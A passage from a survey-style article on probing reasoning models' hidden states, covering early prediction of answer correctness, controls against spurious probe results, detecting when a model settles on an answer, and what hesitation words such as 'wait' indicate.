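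The pooled AUROC also drops to near chance within 16 tokens. Bulut attributes this to information about the problem, which is plentiful in the first hidden states and fades as the model writes. The drop does not match David's data, in which the probe's accuracy within each difficulty group stayed nearly constant up to 512 tokens. The two experiments used different models, and Bulut's had far fewer problems to train on. The reconstruction therefore supports problem difficulty as the explanation for the four-token score more than it explains David's later scores.

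A probe trained on pooled data might also miss a real signal about the attempt. Difficulty separates most of the correct attempts from the incorrect ones, so training does little to make the probe learn anything subtler. To check for this, Bulut subtracted each problem's average hidden state before training, which removes whatever the attempts at a problem have in common. The centred probe (last column) reached 0.556 at 32 tokens, with an interval of 0.522 to 0.588, and stayed between 0.52 and 0.54 from 64 tokens on. The hidden states probably carry some signal about the attempt, but it is weak on average.

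Bulut then trained a separate probe for each problem. At four tokens, three of the 22 problems had high AUROCs, at 0.92, 0.84 and 0.78. In the first two, the failing solutions were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, apparently because the model sometimes answered without reasoning, and the probe could detect this from the start. The third result is less convincing because the highest AUROC for any problem sometimes reached 0.76 when Bulut shuffled the labels, and the centred probe trained on other problems scored only 0.33 on this one. The three problems accounted for 84 of the 2,178 failures. The probes detected no signal on the problems with the most failures, where a warning would have been useful most often.

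### A test fixed in advance

Bulut ran the checks on individual problems after seeing his main results. He also ran a separate test on new traces from two small models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B. For that test, he fixed the predictors, the statistical model and the criterion for success before evaluating the test problems once.

His question-only baseline used the problem's human difficulty rating and topic, five simple properties of its text (such as its length and how many numbers it contained), and which model was answering. He then added 15 summaries of the first 512 tokens, including average entropy, the probability of the sampled tokens, and how far the hidden states moved from one token to the next. The addition would count as a success if the 95% confidence interval for the change in AUROC was above zero.

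It did not. The AUROC for predicting whether the attempt would succeed rose from 0.828 to 0.853, a gain of 0.026 (interval −0.054 to +0.167). The AUROC for predicting whether fresh attempts of at most 4,096 tokens would solve the problem fell from 0.875 to 0.785 (interval for the change −0.213 to +0.033).

The first comparison had only 33 test traces, so the intervals are wide and do not rule out a true gain of 0.1, which would matter in practice. For Gemma, the baseline already ranked all 16 test cases perfectly, so nothing could have improved on it. The within-problem reconstruction is stronger evidence about a probe trained on the full vectors, because the 15 summaries used in this test discard most of what a hidden state contains.

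The reconstruction is also limited to one 7B model and mathematics problems. The 4-bit model's most likely token matched the recorded text about 91% of the time, so its hidden states may differ somewhat from the original model's. All ten points lie within the first 512 tokens of traces that can be many thousands of tokens long.

Bulut predicts that a question-only baseline and a within-problem evaluation would also greatly reduce the scores of probes on intermediate answers, such as those of Zhang and colleagues, but he does not test this. The prediction could be wrong because these probes assess a specific answer already in the text. One trace may also contain both right and wrong intermediate answers, which a predictor that uses only the problem cannot tell apart.

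### Evidence of a signal within problems

Kirin, in a version dated November 2026, finds a clearer early signal than Bulut does. The model is Ouro-RLTT, a looped 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its 48 layers four times per token. The main task is a set of synthetic logic questions that give a few facts and rules and ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown. Kirin sampled four attempts per question, cut each after 48 tokens, and excluded those in which an automatic detector found an answer before the cut. A linear probe predicted each attempt's outcome from hidden states averaged over the prompt and those 48 tokens.

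On the first set of 599 questions, the probe had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities of the sampled tokens. This comparison pools all the questions, and differences in their difficulty account for much of the gap. Prompt length and the number of reasoning steps in the proof alone gave an AUROC of 0.686 on the same answers.

Kirin therefore generated a second set of 1,164 harder questions and planned a comparison with a stronger baseline, which combined token probabilities with six facts about the question, including the number of rules and which option was correct. The baseline had an AUROC of 0.681 and the probe 0.683. Together they reached 0.734, a gain of 0.053 over the baseline with an interval from −0.006 to +0.109. The interval excluded zero in 16 of 31 random divisions of the questions during training, so whether the gain was statistically significant depended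 on the division used.

Comparing answers to the same question gave a clearer result. The second set's held-out data had 73 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer to the same question. The probe scored the correct answer higher in 74% of them, with an interval from 64% to 83%, while the baseline did so in 52%. When Kirin scored every question with a probe that had not been trained on it, the figure was 71% over 237 pairs. The first set gave 68% over 209 pairs. Question difficulty cannot explain these results, though they come from one model and one type of question.

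The probe has no measurable advantage over classifiers that use only the text. Kirin trained a simple classifier on the words and character sequences in the same prompt and 48 tokens, and it ranked the correct answer higher in 75% of the 73 pairs. DeBERTa, a small language model fine-tuned on the same text, reached 72%. The probe may still be convenient, since the model has already computed the hidden states, but the result is no evidence that they contain information about the attempt that the text lacks.

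Kirin's probe seems to detect that the model is about to answer quickly, which on this task usually means answering wrongly. In 78% of the 237 pairs, the conclusion came earlier in the incorrect answer than in the correct one. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly, but only 52% of the others. In Bulut's two clearest problems, failing solutions were also much shorter than successful ones. A probe that detects early answers provides information about the attempt, but it may not help when the model reasons at length and makes an error.

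Two other tests were inconclusive because their intervals included 50%, the rate expected by chance. On GSM8K word problems, where timing barely separated correct from incorrect answers, Kirin's probe ranked the correct attempt higher in 53% of 253 pairs (interval 45% to 61%). On a closely related model, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, it did so in 57% of 102 pairs (interval 46% to 67%).

Bulut and Kirin may disagree less than their main results suggest. Kirin's positive result comes from logic answers limited to 448 tokens, so 48 tokens can be a sizable part of the reasoning. Bulut tested the start of much longer mathematical traces. Kirin's probe also combined three layers from all four loops and averaged over many tokens, while Bulut's used four tokens from the last layer. On mathematics, neither found a strong average signal early in the trace. Both papers are single-author preprints with only a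 few dozen problems in their main within-problem comparisons, so other researchers need to repeat the tests on larger models and more tasks.

### Signals near the end of a trace

Signals that separate correct from incorrect attempts at the same problem are stronger later in the trace. Zhou and colleagues averaged their log-probability gap over windows at the start and end of traces. Windows at the start ranked problems by pass rate about as well with roughly the first 1,000 tokens as with more, but were near chance at separating attempts at the same problem. Windows at the end separated those attempts better. When they scored only the tokens of the final answer, the within-problem AUROC averaged 0.633, which is still modest.

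They used this difference to reduce computation. The first 1,000 tokens of each attempt helped determine how many attempts to sample, with fewer for problems that looked easy, and the last 500 tokens determined the weight of each attempt's vote on the answer. Compared with a majority vote over 256 attempts, this method used 82.4% fewer tokens and raised accuracy from 78.71% to 79.54%. Nearly all the token savings came from the early signal, which mostly reflects problem difficulty, so a score can be useful even if it doesn't predict which individual attempts are right.

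Hidden-state probes show a similar gap between pooled and within-problem scores, even after the model has finished reasoning. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed a linear probe at the last token before the answer and tested it on four sets of factual questions, with ten attempts per question. The within-question AUROC was 0.650 for Qwen3-14B and 0.637 for Ministral-3-8B, 0.07 to 0.24 below the pooled values, depending on the dataset. Counting how many attempts gave the same answer worked at least as well. Using the probe to choose among attempts worked about as well as a majority vote.

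This is the closest evidence on Bulut's prediction about intermediate answers, and it agrees with it. But it concerns final answers to factual questions, where a model mostly either remembers the fact or doesn't. A mathematical trace contains steps that can be right or wrong, so a probe on its intermediate answers might do better.

### Other ways to get a false positive

Comparing attempts at the same problem controls for the problem's difficulty, but a probe can still succeed for reasons unrelated to predicting the outcome. Kirin audited earlier versions of the same work and found several errors of this kind.

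One problem with the earlier versions was that the answer was often already in the text. They cut each logic answer at the line beginning "FINAL ANSWER" and described the prediction as coming strictly before the answer. When Kirin checked 1,557 answers, 56% had stated the correct conclusion before that line, so the probe could succeed by recognizing an answer the model had already given. For the new tests, Kirin chose the cut without looking at which answers were right, using the longest prefix at which at least 75% of the training answers had stated no conclusion. Kirin also read 20 prefixes by hand and found no answers in them. The detector for stated conclusions later turned out to have missed one way of formatting the final answer. This affected 15 answers in the first set, and removing them did not change the finding.

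The GSM8K test had a related flaw. To keep the answer out of the text, the earlier procedure cut each solution at the first appearance of the correct number, if that came before the final-answer line. Unlike correct solutions, incorrect ones may never contain that number, so the length of the text depended partly on whether the solution was right, and a probe could use it as a clue to the label.

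Many GSM8K labels reflected whether the model had run out of tokens as well as whether its answer was right. With a limit of 224 new tokens, 60.6% of answers counted as correct. With 448, the model was right in 94.2% of the cases where the software could extract an answer. Of 2,400 answers, the original labels had marked 747 as wrong although they were right. A probe trained on such labels may learn to predict which solutions will be long, which is useful for managing a token budget, rather than which will be correct. The same ambiguity affects any study that counts unfinished traces as failures.

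Labels can also depend on which answer the software extracts. Kirin's model often kept writing after it had answered, and the original software took the last answer. Taking the first answer instead changed 77 of the 1,745 labels in the first logic set. The probe's AUROC rose slightly, from 0.758 to 0.777, but that of the text classifier, DeBERTa, fell from 0.770 to 0.523, which is near chance. The comparison between the two is therefore much less reliable on the first set than on the second.

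Leakage between training and test data caused another error. In earlier work, Kirin built several rows of data from each source item and split the rows at random, so rows from the same item could end up in both the training and test data. Suppose a model fails all four attempts at a problem, and three of them are in the training data while the fourth is in the test data. A probe can learn to recognize the problem and label the fourth attempt a failure without learning anything that applies to new problems. Putting all attempts at a problem on the same side of the split prevents this.

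A control can also fail unnoticed. To measure what hidden states add to simple features such as length, Kirin tried combining the two and compressing them together. There were 24,576 numbers from the hidden states and only a handful of simple features, so the compression gave the simple features almost no weight (0.011% in one dataset). The combined predictor then behaved like the probe alone, so the comparison did not show what the hidden states added. Compressing only the hidden states and adding the simple features afterwards fixed the problem.

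### A checklist of controls

The order below runs from the controls that any study can apply to those that require more data.

1. Split the data by problem, with all attempts at a problem on the same side. Near-duplicate problems belong together too. In their number puzzle, Nwadike and colleagues put all problems with the same target on one side because their solutions could be almost identical. Choices such as which layer to use need separate data as well. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026), a study of models that do not write strictly from left to right, groups its attempts by problem but reports the best layer's score on the same data used to choose that layer, which tends to make the score too high.

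2. Compare the probe with a question-only baseline. Human difficulty ratings and simple properties of the text are a minimum. A probe on the last token of the prompt is a stronger baseline, because it includes what the model has computed about the problem before writing anything. The useful figure is how much the AUROC rises when the probe's score is added to the baseline, with a confidence interval.

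3. Train a text classifier on exactly the same prefix. A weak classifier can make hidden states look more informative than they are. In Kirin's first set, under the original labels, the probe beat the simple word-based classifier by 0.118, but DeBERTa did as well as the probe.

4. Control for length and position. Cutting every trace at the same token count removes differences in the length of the prefix, but the probe may still predict how long the whole trace will be. Subhnil and colleagues removed the part of their probe's score that a regression could predict from trace length, difficulty and the type of answer. In one of their pooled evaluations, a rule based on length beat both of their probes in all 20 runs. For models that act in several steps, *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) compares successful and failed attempts only at the same step of the same task.

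5. Sample several attempts per problem. Only problems with both correct and incorrect attempts help, and easy problems rarely provide them. If the model succeeds with probability *p*, then *k* attempts include both outcomes with probability 1 − pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ. For a problem the model solves 95% of the time, that is 19% with four attempts and 56% with 16. For one it solves half the time, four attempts are enough in 88% of cases.

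6. Report the within-problem AUROC, along with the number of problems behind it and how their scores were averaged. Counting every pair equally gives more weight to problems with a balanced mix of outcomes, since eight correct and eight incorrect attempts yield 64 pairs while 15 and one yield only 15. Weighting by failures, as Bulut did, emphasizes hard problems and gave his three most predictable problems about 4% of the total weight. An equal average over the 22 problems would have given them 14%. The confidence interval should come from resampling whole problems, because pairs from the same problem are not independent.

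## Detecting when the model has settled on an answer

Some probes predict which answer a model will give, whether or not that answer is right. Researchers use them to detect when a model has settled on an answer, meaning that further reasoning would not change it.

A settled answer may still be wrong, which is easy to overlook when a model is usually right. If 90% of its final answers are right, a probe that predicts the final answer will usually predict the right answer too. But when the model's final answer is wrong, the probe predicts that wrong answer, and these are the cases where a user would want a warning.

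### Settling on a wrong answer

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, give an exact definition for yes-or-no questions. (They are a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who probed intermediate answers.) At each token, they compute how probable it is that the model would continue with a "yes" verdict or a "no" verdict, and take the difference of the logarithms:

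δ = log p(yes) − log p(no)

If only these two answers are possible, the probability of "yes" is σ(δ), so a δ of 2 gives a probability of 0.88. The commitment time is the first token at which δ favours the eventual answer by at least 2 and after which the preference does not flip before the answer appears in the text.

They tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct on short tasks, such as deciding whether the sum of four numbers is even, with a fixed format that put the verdict last. The answer appeared after about 37 to 54 tokens on average, and the commitment time came 17 to 31 tokens earlier. On a task that compared two sums, the model was right 84% of the time. Eight of its wrong responses also met the definition of commitment, on average 19 tokens before the answer appeared. The definition can be applied only after the response is finished, because it depends on the eventual answer and on the absence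 of later flips, and a strong preference partway through a trace may still reverse.

*The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) applies a similar definition to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about images. In 33.8% of its multiple-choice errors, the wrong option was already the most probable by the midpoint of the reasoning and stayed so at every later checkpoint. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) describes a more extreme case, using a single question where the right answer is to drive but walking is tempting. Over 210 attempts with various prompts, the model it tested gave a definite answer 204 times, and 194 of those answers were wrong. When the model could reason for up to 4,096 tokens, 85% to 100% of its answers were still wrong, depending on the prompt. Results from one question can't establish how common such cases are, but they show that a model can give the same wrong answer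 in nearly all of its attempts.

### Predicting the final answer in *Reasoning Theater*

In March 2026, Boppana and colleagues released a study of how early one can predict a reasoning model's final choice on a four-option question. They used DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS-120B. The questions came from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the MMLU benchmark that covers 57 subjects and mostly requires recall, and from GPQA Diamond, whose science questions usually take several steps to solve.

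At each point in a trace, they compared three predictions of the model's own final answer. The first came from an attention probe, and the second was a forced answer. For the third, they gave the text so far to another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked which option the writer was leaning toward. They told this monitor not to solve the question itself and to reply "N/A" if the text showed no leaning.

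The table gives the probe's accuracy at predicting the model's final choice, averaged over all positions in each trace and then over questions. Guessing would give 25%.

| Model | Questions | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 671B | MMLU | 88.0% |
| Distilled Qwen, 32B | MMLU | 73.4% |
| Distilled Qwen, 14B | MMLU | 71.8% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | MMLU | 64.5% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | MMLU | 55.4% |
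| DeepSeek-R1, 671B | GPQA Diamond | 67.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | GPQA Diamond | 50.7% |

These figures are probably somewhat high, because Boppana and colleagues report results from the layer and training settings that did best on the test questions. The GPQA figures come from probes trained on MMLU, so the change of benchmark may account for part of the drop.

The methods differed most at the start of a trace. On MMLU, the probe and the forced answer were well above chance before the reasoning began, while the monitor could not identify the answer until later. On a question about a historical term, the probe was more than 90% confident in one option before DeepSeek-R1 had written anything. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all the options three times, but the probe's confidence did not change. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning "performative", though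 their summary says they do not mean the model is being deceptive.

The gap between the probe and the monitor measures how late the text reveals an answer, but it does not show that the hidden states contain something a capable reader could not work out. DeepSeek-R1 is usually right on easy questions, so anyone who knows the answer can predict its choice from the question alone, but the researchers told the monitor not to do that. They also did not compare the probe with a natural question-only baseline, such as another model's answers to the same questions.

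### Easy recall and hard questions

On GPQA Diamond, the three methods started with lower accuracy and improved more gradually. To quantify the difference between the two tests, Boppana and colleagues compared the slopes of the accuracy curves over the trace. A value near 0 means the monitor's accuracy rises about as fast as the other method's.

| Model and questions | Probe and monitor | Forced answer and monitor |
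|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast is sharp for DeepSeek-R1, but for GPT-OSS the value on GPQA is still about half the value on MMLU, so its reasoning on hard questions fits the description "genuine" less well. The measure compares only slopes, so a monitor that stayed 30 points behind the probe throughout would score 0. A probe that starts near its maximum also has little room to improve, so a high value partly reflects how predictable the final answer was from the beginning.

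A second comparison varies the model size and keeps the questions fixed. On MMLU, the probe for the largest model reached high accuracy early and levelled off, while the probe for the 1.5B model started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace. The same questions are harder for a small model, so this also suggests that a model's final answer can be predicted earlier when the question is easy for it.

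In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found a similar pattern in five ordinary models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They trained linear probes on the last token before the reasoning to predict the model's final yes-or-no answer. The probes' AUROC was at least 0.988 for spotting anachronisms and judging social behaviour, but only 0.69 to 0.88 for logical deduction, where writing out the reasoning made most of the models more accurate.

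An answer that is predictable this early may still change. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task at most 20% of the correct answers changed. When they substituted a misleading argument, in every model more than half of the answers about anachronisms changed, although the probes had predicted those answers almost perfectly. Boppana and colleagues give an example of an answer changing without any intervention. On a question about Python, the probe's confidence in one option rose to 90% as DeepSeek-R1 worked through the choices. At step 38 the model identified the question as being about Python 3 rather than Python 2 and switched to another option.

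### Why probes on single tokens failed

In Boppana and colleagues' study, linear probes on single tokens scored 31.85%, little better than chance. This was partly because the researchers tested the probes at every position, not only where the model had just stated an answer. The probes also had a harder target to predict than probes on intermediate answers do.

Zhang and colleagues' probe had to detect whether the answer just stated was right. The probe on DeepSeek-R1 had to recover a letter from A to D, even at tokens where the model was working on something else. The answer each letter stands for changes with every question.

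An attention probe also scores tokens linearly before pooling them, so its success suggests that a linear probe could find the answer at some tokens if it were applied to the right ones. Cox and colleagues' probes fit this explanation because they used one token at a fixed position. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* reports correlations of 0.93 to 0.96 between δ and a linear readout of a single hidden state, at tokens throughout the response. Those responses were short and followed a fixed format, so a given position played much the same role in each.

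The linear probe may also have done worse because Boppana and colleagues trained it with settings they had tuned for the attention probe. The attention probe fell to 25.5% when they lowered its learning rate a hundredfold. A linear probe with its own tuned settings might do better than 31.85%, though probably not nearly as well as 88%.

### Locating the commitment boundary

Boppana and colleagues' probe gives a probability for each option at every token, but it doesn't mark the moment when the model settles on an answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues tried to find that moment in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (June 2026). They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-4-26B on mathematics problems (MATH-500 and AIME 2025), logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) and GPQA Diamond.

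They split each trace into sentences and forced an answer after each one. The step confidence pᵢ is the probability of the most likely first token of the answer after sentence *i*. With no reasoning it is p₀, and with the full trace it is pₙ. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise:

Δᵢ = pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

They also set a threshold halfway between the starting and final confidence:

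τ = p₀ + ½(pₙ − p₀)

A sentence at or below the threshold counts as "no guess". A sentence above the threshold is a "final guess" if the forced answer matches the answer given after the full trace, and a "mid-guess" if it doesn't. Here is an invented trace for 17 − 3 × (2 − 6), with a threshold of 0.55.

| Sentence | Forced answer | Confidence | Rise | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no reasoning) | 5 | 0.20 | | no guess |
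| 1 | 12 | 0.30 | 0.10 | no guess |
| 2 | 29 | 0.35 | 0.05 | no guess |
| 3 | 29 | 0.85 | 0.50 | final guess |
| 4 | 29 | 0.90 | 0.05 | final guess |

The boundary is sentence 3, where the rise is five times the next largest. The forced answer has been 29 since sentence 2, so a rule based on the last change of answer would put the boundary one sentence earlier. The largest rise could mark a confident guess that the model later drops. This seems to be rare in the study's data, because nearly all guesses after the boundary matched the final answer and confidence stayed above the threshold.

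One sentence usually accounts for most of the change. For gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, the largest rise was a median of 4.6 times the second largest (interval 4.3 to 4.9, over 3,119 traces). Depending on the dataset, the boundary came after 13% to 23% of the trace's tokens for Gemma and 43% to 68% for gpt-oss-20b.

These averages describe a selected set of traces. Scalena and colleagues dropped every trace in which the model was right without reasoning, and every trace in which reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. The first rule removes cases where the model had the answer from the start. If those cases made up 40% of all traces and counted as settled at 0%, while the rest settled halfway through on average, the overall average would be 30%, not 50%. The second rule removes traces in which the model stayed unsure, which may settle late or never, so the net effect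 on the average location is unknown. The second rule also guarantees a substantial total rise in confidence, but that rise could be spread over many sentences, so the sharpness of the jump is still informative.

The filter also matters for probes because, as described, it removes nearly every trace that ends in a wrong answer. In the remaining traces, final guesses are almost always right and mid-guesses are almost always wrong. Scalena and colleagues trained an attention probe on these labels, using the last token of each recent sentence. On held-out MATH-500 traces from gpt-oss-20b, the probe signalled a final guess too early in 6% of cases and at or soon after the boundary in 92%. But a probe could separate final guesses from mid-guesses in such data by detecting correctness, detecting that the model has settled, or both. Testing it on traces where the model settles on a wrong answer would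 help distinguish these possibilities.

Other ways of measuring when a model settles often give later times. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) measures the share of sampled continuations that end in the same solution as the original trace, on puzzles with more than one valid solution. For gpt-oss-20b, the median share first reached 90% after 80% of the reasoning. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* counts a model as settled only once its forced answer is correct and stays correct at every later point. On arithmetic problems, this happened near the end of the trace. This was true even where the model could often answer correctly before reasoning, because its forced answers became less accurate partway through. The tasks and measures differ, so these times can't be compared directly with the boundary's location.

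### Difficulty or model family

The two main studies disagree about what determines how early a model settles. Boppana and colleagues emphasize question difficulty, while Scalena and colleagues conclude that the model family has a stronger effect.

Data selection explains part of the disagreement. Boppana and colleagues found the largest effect on questions the model could answer at the start, while Scalena and colleagues excluded questions the model got right without reasoning. The exclusion narrows the range of difficulty in their data, so differences between models can more easily outweigh the effect of difficulty.

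The two studies also measure different things. The boundary's location is a fraction of the whole trace, so it depends on how much the model writes after settling. A model that settles after 500 tokens and then checks its work for 2,000 has its boundary at 20%. If it checked for only 500, the boundary would be at 50%, although it took just as much reasoning to reach the answer. Gemma's early boundaries could be due to long checking as much as to quick solving.

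Neither study's results support a single cause. In Boppana and colleagues' study, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS had very different slopes on the same GPQA questions, so the model matters there too. In Scalena and colleagues' study, the boundary for gpt-oss-20b moved by 25 percentage points between datasets. Its MATH-500 traces were also longer when it went through more candidate answers. The median length was 252 tokens for traces with no candidate before the final answer and 893 for those with at least four. The study tested only one model from each family, so a difference between families could come from size, training or the amount of reasoning the settings encourage.

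### Whether later reasoning matters

Scalena and colleagues call the steps after the boundary "epiphenomenal", meaning they accompany the answer without affecting it. To test this, they corrupted numbers in gpt-oss-20b's AIME traces by adding or subtracting up to 5, then forced the model to answer. They either cut the trace at the boundary and corrupted numbers in the remaining text, or kept the full trace and corrupted only numbers after the boundary.

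| Share of numbers corrupted | Answer survives, corruption before the boundary | Answer survives, corruption after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The earlier text clearly matters more in this test, but the conditions are not symmetrical. The model still had the intact derivation when the researchers corrupted the later text, but when they corrupted the earlier text, they also removed the later text, which might have repeated the correct numbers. A fairer comparison would be to corrupt the earlier text and keep the later text. The later text also has some influence, since corrupting half of its numbers changed the answer in 28% of runs.

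The way the boundary is placed also limits what these data can show about checking. Suppose a model is confident in 5, checks its work, finds a sign error and changes its answer to 29. The jump to 29 would normally become the boundary, so the check that corrected the answer would count as reasoning before it. Useful checks therefore tend to fall before the boundary and redundant ones after it. Scalena and colleagues warn against concluding that the later steps are useless, because their study measured only the effect on forced answers.

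Researchers can test whether checking corrects wrong answers by starting from the first candidate answer instead of the boundary. *First Try Matters* (2025) does this and finds that most later reflection confirms the existing answer. Depending on the dataset, reflection took 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), checking after an initial answer corrected only five of DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers, all by changing the format. It corrected none of QwQ's and made three right answers wrong. But when the researchers cut 62 failed traces after the first wrong answer and prompted the models to look for causes and alternatives, 43 ended correctly. This shows that a model can often recover from a wrong answer that its usual checking leaves in place, but since all 62 answers were known to be wrong, it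 does not show how many right answers the same prompt would make wrong.

Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, compare two probabilities at the same point in a trace: πₜ, that the forced answer is right, and the continuation value Vₜ, that the answer will be right if the model goes on. The expected benefit of further reasoning is

Vₜ − πₜ

If Vₜ is 0.5 and πₜ is 0.75, continuing to reason is expected to lower accuracy by 25 percentage points. If πₜ is instead 0.25, continuing is expected to raise accuracy by 25 points. A probe that estimates only Vₜ cannot distinguish these cases, and a probe that detects only whether the model has settled estimates neither value.

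They ran four fresh continuations from each of 379 points where the 1.5B distilled Qwen had a correct forced answer on MATH-500. The continuations were right 96.4% of the time, a loss of 3.6 points (interval 2.2 to 5.2), and at 348 of the points all four kept the right answer. Further reasoning helped more in traces that were still running after 2,048 tokens. Over the next 2,048 tokens, the accuracy of forced answers within the same traces rose by a total of 8.5 points for the 1.5B model and 20.0 for the 7B model. Average accuracy across all unfinished traces fell over the same stretch because traces with correct answers tended to end sooner and drop out of the average.

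Zhou, Rong and Lin also took 90 points where the 1.5B model had the right answer and inserted a sentence saying there was a mistake and giving a wrong answer. When the model was forced to answer immediately afterwards, it was right only 32.2% of the time and gave the inserted answer 64.4% of the time. When it was free to continue reasoning, it ended with the right answer 93.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% without the inserted sentence. This shows a weakness of forced answers as a measure of settling, because they can repeat an answer just given in the text even when the model would soon reject it.

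## What “wait” and other hesitation and checking words indicate

Reasoning models often write "wait", "hmm" or "let me double-check", sometimes long after they have settled on an answer. Readers may take these hesitation markers as signs of doubt. To test this, some researchers measure the model's confidence in an answer around the marker, some compare how often markers appear in correct and incorrect traces, and others stop the model from writing them and see whether accuracy changes.

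These tests can give different results for the same word. If a model rechecks its work mainly on hard problems, "wait" will be more common in traces that end in a wrong answer, even if every recheck helps. If it rechecks routinely, "wait" may appear when its confidence is already high.

### "Wait" before and after the answer becomes likely

In *Oops, Wait*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) studied where "wait" falls relative to a model's progress toward the right answer. They cut reasoning traces at successive points, made the model answer at each, and recorded the probability of the right answer. This probability often jumped instead of rising steadily. They located the jump at the position where the average probability rose most from the four steps before it to the four steps after it. They call a "wait" before the jump a "rethink" and one after it a "recall".

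The invented trace below, for 17 − 3 × (2 − 6), has one of each.

| Step | Text | Probability of 29 if forced to answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 − 6 is 4, and 3 × 4 is 12. | 0.10 |
| 2 | So the answer is 17 − 12 = 5. | 0.05 |
| 3 | Wait, but 2 − 6 is actually −4. | 0.35 |
| 4 | Then 3 × (−4) = −12, and 17 − (−12) = 29. | 0.95 |
| 5 | Wait, but let me double-check. 17 + 12 = 29. | 0.97 |

The probability the model gives the right answer rises most at step 4. The "wait" at step 3 is a rethink that introduces the correction leading to 29. The "wait" at step 5 is a recall. The model already gives the right answer a probability of 0.95, and the check hardly changes it.

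The two labels depend only on position, so a "wait" that opens a useless digression before the jump also counts as a rethink. Locating the jump requires the right answer and the rest of the trace, so someone following a live attempt can't tell which kind of "wait" has just appeared. The method is also of little use for failed attempts, where the probability of the right answer may never jump. For those, Hwang and colleagues only counted how many times the word appeared.

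Even before the jump, "wait" is rarely followed by quick progress in s1.1, one of the models studied. s1.1 and a DeepSeek model both have 32 billion parameters and are built on the same Qwen base, but s1.1 was trained on only about 1,000 examples and the DeepSeek model on about 800,000. In s1.1, just 1.6% of rethinks preceded a rise of close to 100 percentage points within the next 384 tokens. s1.1 wrote about 1.5 times as many rethinks as the DeepSeek model, but each was only about a quarter as likely to precede a rise of more than 80 points. A small training set may teach a model to write "wait" more readily than it teaches the model when to use it. These correlations do not show that "wait" caused the rises.

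In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena and colleagues made a similar comparison before and after the commitment boundary, the point where the model's confidence in an answer rises most. They counted sentences with a marker such as "wait", "but", "check" or "let's" among the first three words, ignoring later markers because a "but" there is often ordinary grammar. In gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-4-26B, the share of sentences with these markers was similar before and after the boundary. "Let's" was somewhat more common before it in two of the models, but no marker shifted in the same direction in all three.

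If 10% of sentences on both sides of the boundary open with a marker such as "wait", the marker doesn't indicate which side the model is on. The words that follow may be more informative. "Wait, but 2 − 6 is actually −4" identifies a specific error, while "let me double-check" could appear anywhere. The result applies mainly to successful attempts, because the researchers' filter removed nearly every trace that ended in a wrong answer.

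Boppana and colleagues' probe allows a more direct comparison, and their two example traces show that apparent reconsideration may or may not be real. In the trace about a historical term, the reconsideration left the probe's confidence unchanged, while in the one about Python it led to a different answer. Two traces cannot show how common each case is, but they show that neither the text nor a confident probe is enough on its own to tell whether the reconsideration is real.

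### What leads a model to write "wait"

Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, looked for the parts of a hidden state that make the word "wait" more or less likely. They used a crosscoder, a network that learns one shared set of features for representing the hidden states of two related models. Each feature is a direction in the space of hidden states, and only a few are active at any token. They trained the crosscoder on layer 15 of the 8B distilled Llama and its base model, with 32,768 features.

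A feature's contribution is the change in the probability of "wait" when the researchers set that feature to zero:

m_j = P(wait) − P(wait, with feature j set to zero)

If the model gives "wait" a probability of 0.30, and 0.22 without the feature, the contribution is 0.08. A feature that holds the word back has a negative contribution. Measuring every feature this way would take more than 32,000 runs of the model per example, so they used a linear approximation:

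m_j ≈ f_j × (v_j · ∇P(wait))

Here f_j is how active the feature is, v_j is its direction, and ∇P(wait) is the gradient, which shows how a small change in the hidden state affects the probability of "wait". One gradient is enough to score every feature. The researchers averaged the scores over 620 traces, each cut just before its first "wait", and kept the features with the 50 highest and 50 lowest average scores.

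The highest features were mostly active where the model backtracked. The lowest were active in more varied places, including where the model restarted from an earlier step, expressed uncertainty or gave its final answer. More of the lowest features than the highest seemed to exist only in the reasoning model and not in its base version, though the method for classifying them is imprecise. Training on reasoning may therefore also teach a model when not to write "wait".

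Troitskii and colleagues tested what the features do by adding or subtracting them while the model looked for three prime numbers that add up to 100. Adding one feature made the model wrap up and answer, while subtracting it made the model stop and look for another solution. Other features made it return to its initial approach, repeat that it didn't know, or bring up unrelated facts. Several of the features that favour "wait" only made the model repeat the word. All these examples come from a single prompt, so they don't show how reliably the features have these effects.

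A larger test used 100 MATH problems whose original traces contained "wait". Accuracy on these problems was 81%. The researchers steered the first 100 tokens with one feature at a time.

| Feature's effect on "wait" | Accuracy | Change in median length |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers its probability | 84% | +28% |
| Lowers its probability | 81% | +39% |
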